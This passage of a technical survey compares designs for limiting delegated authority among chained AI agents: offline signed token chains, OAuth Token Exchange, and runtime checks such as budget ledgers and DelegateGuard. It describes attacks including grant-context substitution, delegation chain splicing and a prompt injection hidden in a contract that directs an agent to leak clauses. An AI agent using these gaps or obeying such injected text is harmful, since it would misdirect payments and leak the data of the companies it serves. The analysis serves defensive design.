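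In a careless design, a holder could add a fact, such as a right to pay supplier C, to widen such a token. Biscuit prevents this by limiting which blocks' facts a rule may use, so facts in a later block do not count as grants from the server.

Niyikiza objects that Biscuit needs a logic engine at every enforcement point, is commonly used without proof of possession, and has no built-in limit on the number of delegations. Asor objects that Biscuit does not use the IETF's token formats. These are reasonable concerns for a company that already runs OAuth software, but none of them shows that a holder could widen a Biscuit token.

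### Verifying the payment agent's chain

The AAT design also uses public-key signatures, but its enforcement points compare tokens instead of accumulating restrictions. Suppose that at 09:15 the payment agent asks to pay supplier A €150. It sends the purchasing agent's token, its own token and a newly signed statement about this payment.

The enforcement point first checks that the chain is not too large and that no token appears in it twice. It verifies the root token's signature with the server's public key and confirms that the root has depth 0, names no parent and has not expired. It then carries out these checks and refuses the payment if any of them fails.

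1. The root contains the purchasing agent's public key. The child's signature must verify with that key, and the child's issuer field must contain the key's fingerprint. An outsider who signs a child with some other key fails here.
2. The child's depth must be exactly one more than the root's and no greater than the root's maximum. Both numbers are 1, so the child passes.
3. The child must expire no later than the root. It expires at 09:30 and the root at 10:00, and neither time has passed.
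4. The child's tools and limits must fit within the root's under the comparison rules. Supplier A is on the root's list, and €200 is below €500.
5. The child must contain the SHA-256 hash of the root's signed contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The enforcement point computes the hash itself and compares the two.
6. The payment must satisfy the child's own limits. It names supplier A and an amount below €200, and it has no arguments that the token does not list.
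7. The signed statement must verify with the payment agent's public key, which the child contains.

The statement in the last step is the proof of possession. It contains the time, the child's identifier, the tool and the exact arguments of the call, so changing €150 to €180 in an intercepted request would invalidate the signature.

Someone who captures both the chain and the statement could still try to repeat the payment. The draft recommends that the enforcement point accept statements whose time is within 30 seconds of its own clock, in either direction, which leaves about a minute for a repeat. For irreversible actions, including payments, the draft requires the enforcement point to record each statement's identifier and refuse any repeat. If the payment company has several enforcement points, they must share this record or require each statement to name the one it is for. A payment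 service therefore needs to keep a record even though the chain can be verified offline, while a service for reading public documents could do without one.

### What a valid signature does not show

Suppose the purchasing agent signs the €800 token from the payment example. The signature is genuine, the depth and expiry are correct, the token contains the right hash, and the payment agent can prove possession of its key. Only the fourth check fails. A valid signature shows who made the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its maker had the authority it grants.

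This matters more for AATs than for macaroons because the enforcement point checks the payment only against the last token. The root's €500 limit affects the result only through the comparison between parent and child, so an enforcement point that skipped this comparison would permit a €600 payment.

An enforcement point could guard against this by also testing the payment against every token in the chain. The €600 payment would then fail at the root even if the comparison were missing or faulty. The draft does not require this extra test, which would add a few comparisons of numbers and lists. The test would never block a legitimate payment, since a valid child permits nothing that its parent forbids.

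The March abstract of Niyikiza's draft called the rule against expanding scope "cryptographically enforced". The June abstract attributes enforcement to the verification algorithm, which is more accurate because cryptography prevents unnoticed changes to a limit, but ordinary code decides whether one limit is narrower than another. Niyikiza identifies the comparison of capabilities as the new part of the design, while the other checks follow patterns long used in deployed systems.

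### What the parent hash prevents

Suppose the company gives the purchasing agent two root tokens, one for each of two batches of invoices. Both permit payments of up to €500 to supplier A, and both contain the agent's only public key. The agent makes a child token from the first token for the payment agent. An employee then finds forged invoices in the first batch, and the company cancels the first token through its own system.

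Without the parent hash, the payment agent could present its child token alongside the second root. The child's signature would verify, because both roots contain the same key, and its depth, expiry and limits would fit. The payment would go through despite the cancellation and appear in the records under the wrong batch. With the hash, the fifth check fails because the child contains the fingerprint of the first root. Niyikiza calls this attack grant-context substitution.

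The hash can also stop a widened token. If the second root permitted €1,000, and the purchasing agent had wrongly signed an €800 child that exceeded the first root's limit, then without the hash the payment agent could conceal the error by presenting the second root as the parent. The hash makes the enforcement point compare the child with its real parent.

### Parent tokens remain valid

When Niyikiza announced the June draft on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) pointed out that it lacks a protection that macaroons have. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous tag, so the recipient cannot go back to the broader version. Every parent AAT stays valid after a child is made from it. Madden asked what would prevent the last agent in a chain from sending the root token back to an earlier agent for reuse.

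Niyikiza replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose. An orchestrator often makes several narrow tokens for different sub-agents and needs to keep its own authority while it does. Every token in the chain contains its holder's public key, so the payment agent cannot use the purchasing agent's token without the purchasing agent's private key.

He conceded that anyone who steals a holder's key gains the token's authority until the token expires or someone revokes it, and that AATs lack the protection Madden described. He also said that the design assumes agents do not share private keys when they delegate. He promised to add the comparison with macaroons to the draft's security considerations, but the latest version is still the one from June, which was already public when Madden wrote.

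The reply answers Madden's question if each agent has its own key, but the verification algorithm does not check this. If a developer runs the purchasing and payment agents in one program and gives both tokens the same key, the payment agent can leave out its own token, present the root alone and pay supplier B €500. The enforcement point would receive a valid chain with one token. The draft advises developers to use different keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, but does not require it.

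The difference also matters when an agent narrows its own authority before reading an untrusted web page. The agent can add a caveat to a macaroon and delete the old version, but with an AAT it has to create a child token for a new key and destroy the old key, or at least put it out of its own reach.

### The drafts by Asor and by Li and colleagues

Two other drafts from 2026 let an enforcement point verify a chain of signed tokens offline. Both rely on DPoP, an OAuth standard in which the sender signs a short proof for each web request. The table compares them with AATs.

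| | Niyikiza | Asor | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent hash in the child | yes | yes | no |
| Meaning of the depth limit | greatest depth of any token | greatest number of tokens in the chain | number of further delegations |
| Rule for comparing amounts | included | included | left to other specifications |
| What the proof of possession covers | tool and arguments | web address and method | web address, method and the whole chain |
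| Cancelling a token early | left to other specifications | cached status lists | request to the server |

Asor and Niyikiza use the same field names for depth but count differently. A maximum of 1 permits one delegation in Niyikiza's AATs but none in Asor's format, because Asor counts the root as one token. An issuer who followed Asor and wrote 2 to allow a single delegation would allow two under the AAT rule. The formats will need a single counting rule if they converge, as Asor intends.

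Asor's eight verification steps also leave two gaps that an implementer has to fill. They compare the chain's length only with the root's maximum, so lowering the maximum in a child token does not stop further delegation. They require a valid signature on every token but specify the trusted key only for the root. Unlike AAT, they do not require the parent's holder to have signed the child. The parent hash cannot replace this requirement, because anyone with a copy of the parent can compute the hash.

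Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the parent hash. They recommend a separate key for each token, so that a child signed with one parent's key is not valid under another. This works if agents follow the recommendation, but the draft allows them to reuse a key for a small group of related tokens. The enforcement point would then accept the child under any parent with that key and broad enough limits. The proof of possession covers the whole chain, which prevents an outsider from swapping tokens in a captured request, but the payment agent can sign a new proof for a different chain.

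Their draft defines how to compare named permissions, intended recipients, times and depth, but not amounts. Until another specification adds a rule for amounts, the purchasing agent cannot pass on a €500 limit in any form, and the enforcement point must refuse any chain with such a limit in a child token. Dropping the limit might leave a child token that permits "pay" with no maximum, so Li and colleagues require the enforcement point to reject a chain if leaving out one part of a permission could increase what the rest allows.

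### Cancelling a token early

A service that never contacts the authorization server will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Suppose the company discovers at 09:15 that the payment agent is following a forged invoice. The payment agent's token works for another 15 minutes, and the purchasing agent's works for another 45, during which the purchasing agent can make new child tokens. Niyikiza accepts this as an inherent limitation of offline verification, leaves revocation to other specifications and recommends short lifetimes, with the last token in the chain lasting only as long as one call is likely to take. The company could set its enforcement points to stop trusting the server's signing key, but this would also disable every other chain from that server.

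Li and colleagues define a request for cancelling a token. The token's holder or the agent that signed it can send the chain to the authorization server, with proof that the sender has the right key. The server records the cancellation, which applies to every chain that contains the token. But the draft provides no way to pass this record to services that verify chains offline. The server also sends the same reply whether it accepts the request or finds the token invalid.

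The server can identify a cancelled token by a hash of its exact text. With ECDSA, a common signature method, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one, which would change the hash and let a cancelled token keep working. Li and colleagues prevent this by requiring enforcement points to accept only one of the two forms.

In Asor's design, a token can refer to a status list that enforcement points download and store. If the payment company downloaded a new list every five minutes, a cancelled token could still work for up to five minutes after the server published the change. The company would need to connect occasionally, but not for each delegation or payment.

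Offline delegation also makes it hard to limit total spending. The purchasing agent can give each of ten agents a token for €200, and every token is valid under a parent that permits €500 per payment. The authorization server has no record of these tokens, and each enforcement point checks only the chain it receives. The payment services would need a shared running total to limit the ten agents to €1,000 combined. Asor leaves any limit on the number of child tokens to whoever runs the issuing system.

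### The size of the chain

Each delegation adds a token to every later request. Niyikiza estimates that one AAT is 1 to 4 kilobytes. Many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes in a request's header, which normally carries access tokens, so a chain of two or more tokens will often exceed the limit. He recommends that agents send the chain in the request body instead, and that enforcement points refuse chains above 256 kilobytes.

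Li and colleagues put the whole chain in the header. They note that it grows with each delegation and that implementers must allow for the header size limits of every server along the way. Their format allows up to 65,535 further delegations, far more than a header could hold. Asor suggests a maximum chain length of about five. For a purchasing agent with one or two levels below it, configuring the servers can mostly take care of header size, but a system in which agents repeatedly delegate to one another could quickly reach the servers' limits.

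### Dependence on every enforcement point

Every service that accepts chains has to run the whole check correctly. Niyikiza states this as an assumption of the design, because a service that skips the comparison gives no protection, however well the agents made their tokens. If a company's tokens are valid at ten services and one omits the comparison, an agent can use a widened token there. The company may not be able to inspect that service if another organisation runs it.

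A correct enforcement point also relies on the agents in the middle of the chain. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent can sign a child token for the wrong supplier, and that token will pass every check if the parent permits that supplier. The draft gives this as a reason to limit depth, because each delegation adds an agent whose choices the enforcement point has to accept.

Asor regards offline chains and an online delegation server as two halves of one design. The limits, hashes and expiry rules in the tokens let an offline service reconstruct what the server would already have on record. Asor considers these features redundant if a server takes part in every delegation.

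## The case for asking the authorization server at every step

An authorization server that issues every child token already has a record of the parent, so agents don't have to carry a chain and services don't have to verify one. The server can also take account of information that a signed token cannot contain, such as a decision that morning to stop paying supplier B. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) contrasts this design with Niyikiza's offline tokens. The server has to take part in every delegation, but this lets it compare each child with its parent and cancel a whole chain within seconds.

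The protection this gives depends on the rule the server applies. OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens leaves most of that rule to whoever configures the server.

### The payment example in OAuth Token Exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the request and the reply. The IETF published this standard in January 2020 as RFC 8693, and several of the 2026 proposals for AI agents build on it.

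Suppose a finance manager has authorised the purchasing agent. The agent's token lists the manager as its subject and the agent as the party acting for the manager. At 09:10, the purchasing agent asks the server for a token that the payment agent can use. The main fields of the request are as follows.

| Field | Status | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| subject_token | required | the purchasing agent's token |
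| actor_token | optional | a token that identifies the payment agent |
| resource or audience | optional | the payment service |
| scope | optional | pay |

The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token, which might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
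  }
}
```

The outer "act" (actor) entry names the agent now acting for the manager, and the entry nested inside it names the previous agent. If the request has no actor token, the new token can only support what Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The new token then identifies only the manager, so the payment service cannot tell that an agent is making the payment.

This request leaves out supplier A, the €200 limit and the 09:30 expiry. A scope is a list of names separated by spaces, and each service decides what its names mean. The request has no field for a start or expiry time, so the server chooses the lifetime. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth standard from 2023 (RFC 9396), lets a client send structured entries instead of bare names. An example in Sweeney's draft uses such an entry to let an agent list and fetch files in one folder until a stated time, with at most 10 calls.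 A similar entry could name supplier A and a maximum of €200. But Sweeney notes that RFC 9396 has no rules for narrowing these entries, so someone still has to define how to check that one entry is narrower than another.

A request for several services can also cover more than the agent intends. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to read from the invoice archive and pay through the payment service. If it lists both the read and pay scopes and both services in one request, then under the standard it is requesting every scope at every service. That includes permission to read from the payment service, which might expose the salaries it has paid. A server that compared the scopes and the services separately would miss the extra permission, because neither list contains anything new.

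### What the standard leaves to the server

The table separates the requirements of Jones and colleagues from the choices they leave open.

| Subject | Required | Left to the server or its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | validate each token in the request | what makes each kind of token valid |
| Requesting client | no fixed method of authentication | whether to authenticate it, and how |
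| Scope | report the issued scope if it differs from the requested scope | whether the issued scope fits within the parent's |
| Expiry | no limit based on the parent | how long the new token lasts |
| Cancellation | no effect on tokens already exchanged | whether cancelling a parent cancels its children |
| Earlier actors | ignore them in access decisions | whether to record them in the token |

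The standard does not require a new token's scope to be a subset of the original's. A server could receive a token for "pay", return one for "pay" and "change-bank-details", and still comply. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but do not require either. They left out a subset rule because the protocol also accepts tokens from other issuers and in other formats. The permissions in those tokens may have no names in common with those in the new token, so comparing scope names would not work everywhere.

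Even the standard's own example of delegation produces a token that outlasts its parent. The server receives a subject token about 50 seconds before it expires and issues a token with the same scope that lasts an hour, so the new token expires 59 minutes and 10 seconds after the subject token. This could be defensible, because the subject token is addressed to the authorization server and its expiry may only be the deadline for exchanging it. In the payment example, however, the purchasing agent's authority ends at 10:00. A server that treated 10:00 as only an exchange deadline could give the payment agent a token at 09:59 that worked until 10:59.

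### The refresh-token rule

OAuth has a stricter scope rule for refresh tokens, which a client uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Under RFC 6749, OAuth's core specification from 2012, the requested scope "MUST NOT include any scope not originally granted by the resource owner". If the client doesn't specify a scope, the server treats the request as one for the full scope originally granted. *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a 2024 thread on the OAuth mailing list, discusses how to apply this rule after a client has requested a narrower scope.

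The rule compares each request with the original grant, not with the most recent token. If the manager granted "read" and "pay", the purchasing agent could refresh for "read" alone and later refresh for both. In the same thread, Sachin Mamoru quoted the vendor Curity's documentation, which says that its server carries a reduced scope over to later tokens. Neil Madden considered the specification clear, regardless of what one vendor did. Returning to the original scope may be harmless when one client holds every token, but in a chain of agents it would repeat the mistake of comparing a child only with the root.

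Refresh tokens can also prolong a delegation. *Delegation Without Escalation*, a self-published paper (Hasbini, 2026), gives the example of a 60-minute access token and a 90-day refresh token, and recommends that neither outlast the original delegation. Jones and colleagues expect that servers will not usually issue a refresh token in an exchange, but they allow it when a client needs access after the original credential has expired. In that case, the child token outlasts its parent by design.

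### Tokens that cross services and companies

An outside payment company may have its own authorization server, which does not accept tokens from the purchasing company's server. IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) describes how the purchasing agent can exchange its token at its own company's server for a signed grant, then present the grant to the payment company's server, which issues an access token for its own services. Sweeney observes that this method preserves identity from one step to the next but does not restrict what each step may permit.

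The two companies may also use different names for permissions. If the purchasing company's "pay" becomes "transfers.create" at the payment company, neither server can compare the two names without an agreed table. The table would also have to state whether "transfers.create" includes scheduling future payments, which "pay" might not include.

Transaction Tokens, another IETF proposal, carry information about a request through a series of services inside one organisation. Sweeney says they do this once authorization exists, so they do not replace the decision about whether a child may have that authorization. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the acting party across signed grants, access tokens and Transaction Tokens. An investigator following one payment through all three may therefore find the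 same agent described differently in each.

### What earlier "act" entries may be used for

An investigator can read the nested "act" entries as a history of the delegation, but the payment service is not allowed to base its decision on them. Jones and colleagues restrict access decisions to the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and call earlier actors "informational only". Even if the standard allowed it, a service could not use the entries to compare a child with its parent, because they contain only identities and no scopes, amounts or expiry times.

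Even if the company discovers that an attacker controls the purchasing agent, under the standard the payment service may not refuse a token merely because that agent appears as an earlier actor. So the authorization server has to refuse further exchanges and cancel the tokens it has already issued.

The list of actors may be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the list. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of it a recipient can see.

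### Delegation chain splicing

In February 2026, a message to the OAuth mailing list described a way to make the authorization server sign a false delegation history. The accompanying write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes combining a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another.

Suppose the company also has a transfer agent, which pays salaries on behalf of the payroll manager. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent obtains the transfer agent's token from a shared log. The attacker then has the purchasing agent send the server two tokens. The subject token is the one that lets the purchasing agent act for the finance manager, and the actor token is the transfer agent's. Both signatures are valid, so the server issues a token that lets the transfer agent act for the finance manager and lists the purchasing agent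 as the earlier actor. The standard does not require the server to check that the two tokens belong to the same delegation.

The new token may permit exactly what the finance manager's token permitted, so it would pass a comparison of scopes, but its holder is an agent that nobody chose for this work. The AAT parent hash prevents a related substitution in offline chains. The write-up also includes a case in which the transfer agent willingly hands over its token, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary delegation to a new agent. The fault there is that nobody authorised the purchasing agent to choose that recipient.

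The write-up rates the problem as critical for systems that use the history in access decisions or audits. The standard forbids using the history in access decisions, so the stronger argument for this rating concerns audits, where a false history could lead auditors to blame the wrong agent. The analysis is based on the text of the specification and includes no test against a running server.

One proposed fix is for the server to refuse any actor not listed in "may_act", an optional field in the subject token for naming permitted actors. The same proposal would add an intended recipient to each "act" entry, so that a service can check that every recipient became the next actor. The server would also sign a receipt for each delegation.

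Ayesha Dissanayaka replied on the list that agents often discover which helper they need only during a task, so naming every actor in advance would be impractical. Dissanayaka was considering an extra step in which the agent asks the server for a token addressed to the helper it has found. The server would check its policy or ask the user, and at the exchange it would require the token's intended recipient to match the actor. Chiradeep (2026), who had reported the problem, supported this but warned that the attacker could ask for a token addressed to the transfer agent. The match would then succeed, so only the policy check could stop the attack. Tokens with several intended recipients, or none, would also weaken the match.

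Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued in March that each exchange is a risk decision for the server, that no single rule would suit every deployment, and that the matter belonged in a separate draft. He also rejected the write-up's real-world precedent, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's identity service, because its causes were unsigned tokens and a missing check on the customer's identity. Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented and narrowed the request to naming the attacks in the specification. He added that, as far as he knew, no mainstream authorization server validates the integrity of delegation chains. This is one participant's impression, but a server's support for RFC 8693 does not imply that it performs such a check.

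Sweeney's draft, published in July, requires the server to sign a receipt for every delegation. The receipt lists the identifiers of the parent and child tokens, the names of both agents and the narrowed permissions. The child token refers to this receipt, so a verifier can trace the token back to the user's original consent.

### The delegation_chain claim

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes involving the authorization server in every delegation and keeping a history that services can verify. The access token's "delegation_chain" field lists the delegations from newest to oldest. Each record contains the delegating agent, the receiving agent, the time, an optional policy and the server's signature. The draft also recommends a signature from the delegating agent, so that a compromised server cannot invent a delegation on its own. This protection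 is not guaranteed, because the agent's signature is optional and services are only advised to check it.

Before issuing a token, the authorization server must check that the parent token is valid and permits delegation, that the receiving agent is genuine, and that the requested scope is narrower than the parent's. The service that receives the token then verifies the server's signatures and checks that each delegation was made by the recipient of the previous one and that the policies never become wider. Unlike the "act" entries in RFC 8693, these delegation records affect the access decision.

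The draft is inconsistent about whether a delegation may carry the same authority as its parent. The server's rules require a "strict subset", which would forbid the purchasing agent from delegating all of its own authority, but the definition of the policy field accepts an equal policy. Policies can be programs in Rego, a general policy language. The rules for servers and services require each policy to be narrower than its parent but give no method for comparing two programs. If an agent leaves out the optional policy, that record has no policy to compare.

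One of the draft's examples contains a widened child. Agent B receives a policy that permits only the action "cart_op", then gives agent C permission for "inventory_check" on one item. A longer example in the appendix adds "inventory_op" to B's policy, but that is still a different action name from "inventory_check". Unless the company has defined one action as part of the other, C can do something that B could not. The slip shows how easily a person reading two policies can miss a widened child, though it is not evidence about any running server. The version that contains these examples expired on 18 September 2026.

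### Fast cancellation and its costs

Sweeney's draft requires the server to cancel a token within one second and all its descendants within five, but it reports no measurements of these times. To meet the limits, the draft routes every action, as well as every delegation, through the server. The server stores the user's credentials. To make a payment, an agent sends its token to the server, which calls the payment service and returns only the result. An agent that follows a forged invoice can still misuse its permissions, but it can't leak a password or access token for the payment service because it has none.

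A server that only exchanges tokens cannot guarantee that a cancellation takes effect as quickly. In the design by Jones and colleagues, cancelling a parent token does not affect its children, and a payment service that checks signatures locally detects a cancellation no sooner than it would with an offline chain. The server's record is also complete only if it logs every exchange and agents do not share tokens privately.

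Central control has a clearer advantage in limiting total spending, which is hard to do with offline chains. If the purchasing agent has a €1,000 budget and asks for ten child tokens of €200 each, the server can keep a running total and refuse any after the fifth. If each token permits repeated payments, the server also needs to count the payments or limit each token to one use.

The main drawback is dependence on the server, which is what Niyikiza objects to. Chiradeep, who favours checks at the server, acknowledges that an outage would halt all cooperation between agents, not just new logins. One wrong policy can also widen the authority granted in every chain that passes through the server. In Sweeney's design, an attacker who breaks in may reach every user's credentials.

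The company loses much of its central control when there are several authorization servers. The payment company's server can read a signed statement from the purchasing company's server, but it cannot confirm that the other server compared the child with its parent. Hasbini describes a token whose restrictions one organisation enforces and the next ignores. For a company that runs both its authorization server and its payment service, a subset rule in the server's policy is probably the simplest way to keep a child from exceeding its parent. A payment to another company needs either an agreed policy for both servers or limits that the receiving service can verify itself.

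### What a tester can observe

A tester who cannot see the server's policy can only send requests and examine the results. If the purchasing agent's token permits "pay" and the tester requests "pay" and "change-bank-details", the server may return an error, a token for "pay" alone, or a token for both. The reply helps the tester tell the last two apart, because Jones and colleagues require it to state the issued scope whenever that scope differs from the one requested. A successful reply without a scope therefore means the server granted everything the tester asked for.

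The client may not be able to read the token's contents, and the authorization server's reply doesn't have to include the token's lifetime. The tester then has to use the token, for example by attempting a €600 payment when the parent token's limit is €500, or by presenting the child token after the parent has expired. These attempts also show whether the payment service enforces the limits the server set.

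An error alone is weak evidence that the server compared the requested scopes with the granted ones. In *OAuth refreshing the access token scope bug*, a user of F5's software describes a server that had granted the scopes A, B and C. It refused a refresh for A alone, for A and B, and for the same three scopes in a different order. A test that asked only for an extra scope D would have passed on this server, although the server was only checking for identical text. Requesting a narrower token, which should succeed, would have exposed the fault.

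The server may also refuse a request for other reasons unrelated to the parent, such as a rule that the payment agent cannot obtain tokens after 18:00. The standard has no error code for exceeding the parent's authority, so the tester needs the server's logs or policy to establish the reason. If the child token contains only the names of earlier actors, the logs are also the only place to find the parent's limits. An administrator can change the policy without changing any software or token format, so last week's test result may no longer be accurate.

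## The case for checking again when the agent acts

Suppose the purchasing agent gives the payment agent a correct child token at 09:10, for payments to supplier A of up to €200 until 09:30. At 09:12, an employee pays the supplier's outstanding invoice by hand. At 09:15, the payment agent pays it again. The signatures verify, the child token fits within its parent, and the validity window is still open, so checking the token chain or the server's record of the delegation would not stop the second payment. Some designers conclude that a correct chain is necessary but not enough. They want the enforcement point to work out what an agent may do when it acts, based on the current state of the agents, the task and the budget.

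### Changes between issue and use

Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, treat this as a form of a well-known software fault, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the outdated answer. Their draft covers systems that nobody has broken into. The double payment is an example of what they call "ghost execution", in which a credential continues to authorise actions after the task that justified it has ended.

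The company can revoke the token if somebody notices the change in time, but the person who should revoke it may be unable to. Bucci and colleagues therefore want enforcement points to consider "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a delegation can still authorise, redirect, revoke or confirm the action. The personnel department can trigger the revocation if the finance manager leaves the company, but no single event triggers it if the manager gradually becomes too ill to supervise the agent.

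A later check shortens the gap but can't close it, because a cancellation and a payment request may be crossing the network at the same time, and the payment may arrive first. Bucci and colleagues accept this race as unavoidable, but ask the enforcement point to get the current state before it acts rather than rely on an earlier answer.

### Delegated and effective authority

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, describe the difference with two sets. Delegated authority, D, is the most that an agent's delegations allow it to do. Effective authority, E(t), is the part of D that the agent may use at time t:

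E(t) ⊆ D

A change in circumstances can remove actions from E, and a recovery can restore them, but neither can add an action from outside D. Khan and Syed limit D to the overlap of all the delegations on the path from the user, so a widened token adds nothing to it. An enforcement point that took D from the last token alone would lose this protection.

In the main example, a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to agent B, and B delegates to agent C, which may read and write a protected resource. A monitoring system then reports that A's security has deteriorated. Under the policy, write access depends on A's condition but read access does not, so C can still read but can no longer write, even though C's credential hasn't changed. The enforcement point also refuses the write if the record of A's condition is missing or too old.

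A problem with one agent can lead to restrictions on the agents above it in the chain. If C reads hostile content, the system reassesses the work that B is doing on the same task. It can also limit that branch to a few harmless operations, which Khan and Syed call jail mode. B's unrelated tasks continue as before.

Khan and Syed give worked examples but no experiments. Their rules determine what happens after a monitor, which is separate software, reports a problem. C keeps its full authority if the monitor misses an attack on A, and may have to stop legitimate work if the monitor raises a false alarm.

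### Two valid tokens and one budget

In the payment example, the €500 limit applied to each payment. Suppose it were a total budget instead, and the purchasing agent gave each of two payment agents a child token with a €500 budget. Neither token exceeds its parent, but together the two agents can spend €1,000.

The set rule cannot detect this, because the members of A(T) are single actions. Every payment that either child permits is one that the parent also permits, so A(child₁) and A(child₂) are both subsets of A(parent). A total is a limit on all the payments together. If the first agent spends x₁ and the second spends x₂, the company needs

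x₁ + x₂ ≤ 500

and neither token contains both numbers. Making the tokens smaller does not solve the problem either. If each token had a budget of €250, its holder could present it at two payment services, and each service would find €250 unspent. The text of a token stays the same after a payment, so something outside the token has to record the spending.

Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that this difficulty does not depend on the token format. Suppose two services each have a record that one unit of budget remains, and then lose contact. Each should approve a request if the other has not received one, but neither can check. If both receive requests, both approve, and they spend two units. For disconnected services to keep approving requests without overspending, the system must assign each unit to one of them before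 the connection fails.

### Exclusive credits and lost replies

Zhu and Wang's design divides a budget into credits, each with one owner at a time. To delegate, an agent moves credits from its own balance to the child's. If the purchasing agent has €500 and moves €250 to each of two payment agents, it has nothing left to spend or delegate. Each payment agent can spend its share without checking with the other, as long as it can reach its own ledger and the payment gateway.

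Dividing the budget correctly at the start doesn't guarantee that the agents will stay within it. Suppose the first payment agent sends €250 and the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the system assumes that the payment failed and returns the €250 to the purchasing agent, which passes it to the second payment agent. The second agent now has €500 and spends all of it. The first payment then completes, and the company has spent €750.

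To prevent this, the ledger reserves the money before the agent sends the payment. It then moves the money into quarantine and, in the same step, signs a permit that the gateway must verify. The gateway accepts each operation only once. Money leaves quarantine if the gateway's signed receipt shows what the payment cost, or if a signed certificate shows that the payment did not happen and no longer can. The passage of time is never enough. At every moment, the following sum must hold:

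available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued

After the lost reply, €250 is in quarantine and the second agent has €250, for a total of €500. If nobody can find out what happened, the quarantined money stays locked until an administrator writes it off.

Zhu and Wang first tested small models of the design. An exhaustive search of the largest, which had two units of budget and two actors, covered 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. They then ran a prototype through ten schedules of crashes, repeated messages and late payments, killing a running process nine times. A separate checker found no overspending in any run. When they changed the prototype to refund money after a timeout, the checker detected the fault.

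The median local call took 9.7 to 12.0 milliseconds depending on the schedule, including the time to start a program. The 95th percentile reached 28 milliseconds in the slowest schedule.

These results support the rule against refunds after a timeout more strongly than they support the delegation of budgets. The prototype did not move credits between separate ledgers or combine credits from several agents. Zhu and Wang examined those operations only in the models and by proof. They used only argument to compare the design with seven alternatives, such as a central counter and a fixed division of the budget. They did not measure how much legitimate work the system would refuse while money was in transit or quarantine.

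### Reading a file and sending an email

Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) considers an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email to people outside the company. The agent may need both permissions for its work, but together they allow it to leak the documents. A child token with both permissions does not exceed a parent that has both.

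An enforcement point can keep an agent from leaking confidential data by tracking the data or by recording the agent's actions. If it tracks the data, an agent that has read a confidential contract can still send an unrelated email, but a message containing the contract can go only to approved destinations. Recording actions is simpler because it requires only a list of what the agent has done, but it blocks more legitimate work, since the agent may be unable to send any external email after reading any confidential file.

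### Tracking the data with DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tracks data with software that runs outside the language model and decides whether to allow each action that moves data. A grant names its holder, its purpose, the labels of the data the holder may handle, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more levels of delegation may follow. The systems that supply the data attach the labels, so a contract, for example, arrives marked as confidential.

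In one example, an orchestrator asks a second agent to format a contract summary. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send certain clauses to an outside web address. The second agent's grant allows it to send the clauses only to the user, so the software refuses the transfer even if the model follows the instruction. When somebody cancels a grant, the software also cancels every grant made from it, and before each action it checks that every grant in the chain is still active. However, it compares a new grant with its parent only once, when an agent requests the new grant, so the check before each action would not detect a mistake in that comparison.

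The main test set contained 45 attacks, each with a matching legitimate task. The attacks covered five kinds of office work, three places to hide the hostile instruction and three violations: sending data to an outside address, widening a grant, and acting after cancellation. DelegateGuard refused all 45 attacks and permitted all 45 legitimate tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this mainly shows that the code follows its specification, because each attack involved an action the grant plainly excluded. Of two small language models tested, one proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and the other in 44, and DelegateGuard refused all of these proposals.

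They also ran complete workflows under five treatments, with 45 attacked and 45 legitimate runs for each.

| Treatment | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Data labels without delegation records | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

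A fixed list of destinations did as well as DelegateGuard on these measures, but not in ten additional cases. In five, somebody had cancelled the task before the agent acted, and in the other five the agent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The fixed list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard refused them all. This supports checking the state when the agent acts, although five cancellations are a small sample.

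All the remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check that ignores a message's content can prevent such leaks. If the check allows a harmless comment, it also allows one containing a secret, because the agent, operation, label and destination are the same. Examining the content does prevent the leaks, but the version they tested blocked most of the legitimate work.

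The result also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one outside web address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The check took one to two microseconds, not including the time an agent needs to reach the software.

### Remembering the actions with Bounded Agents

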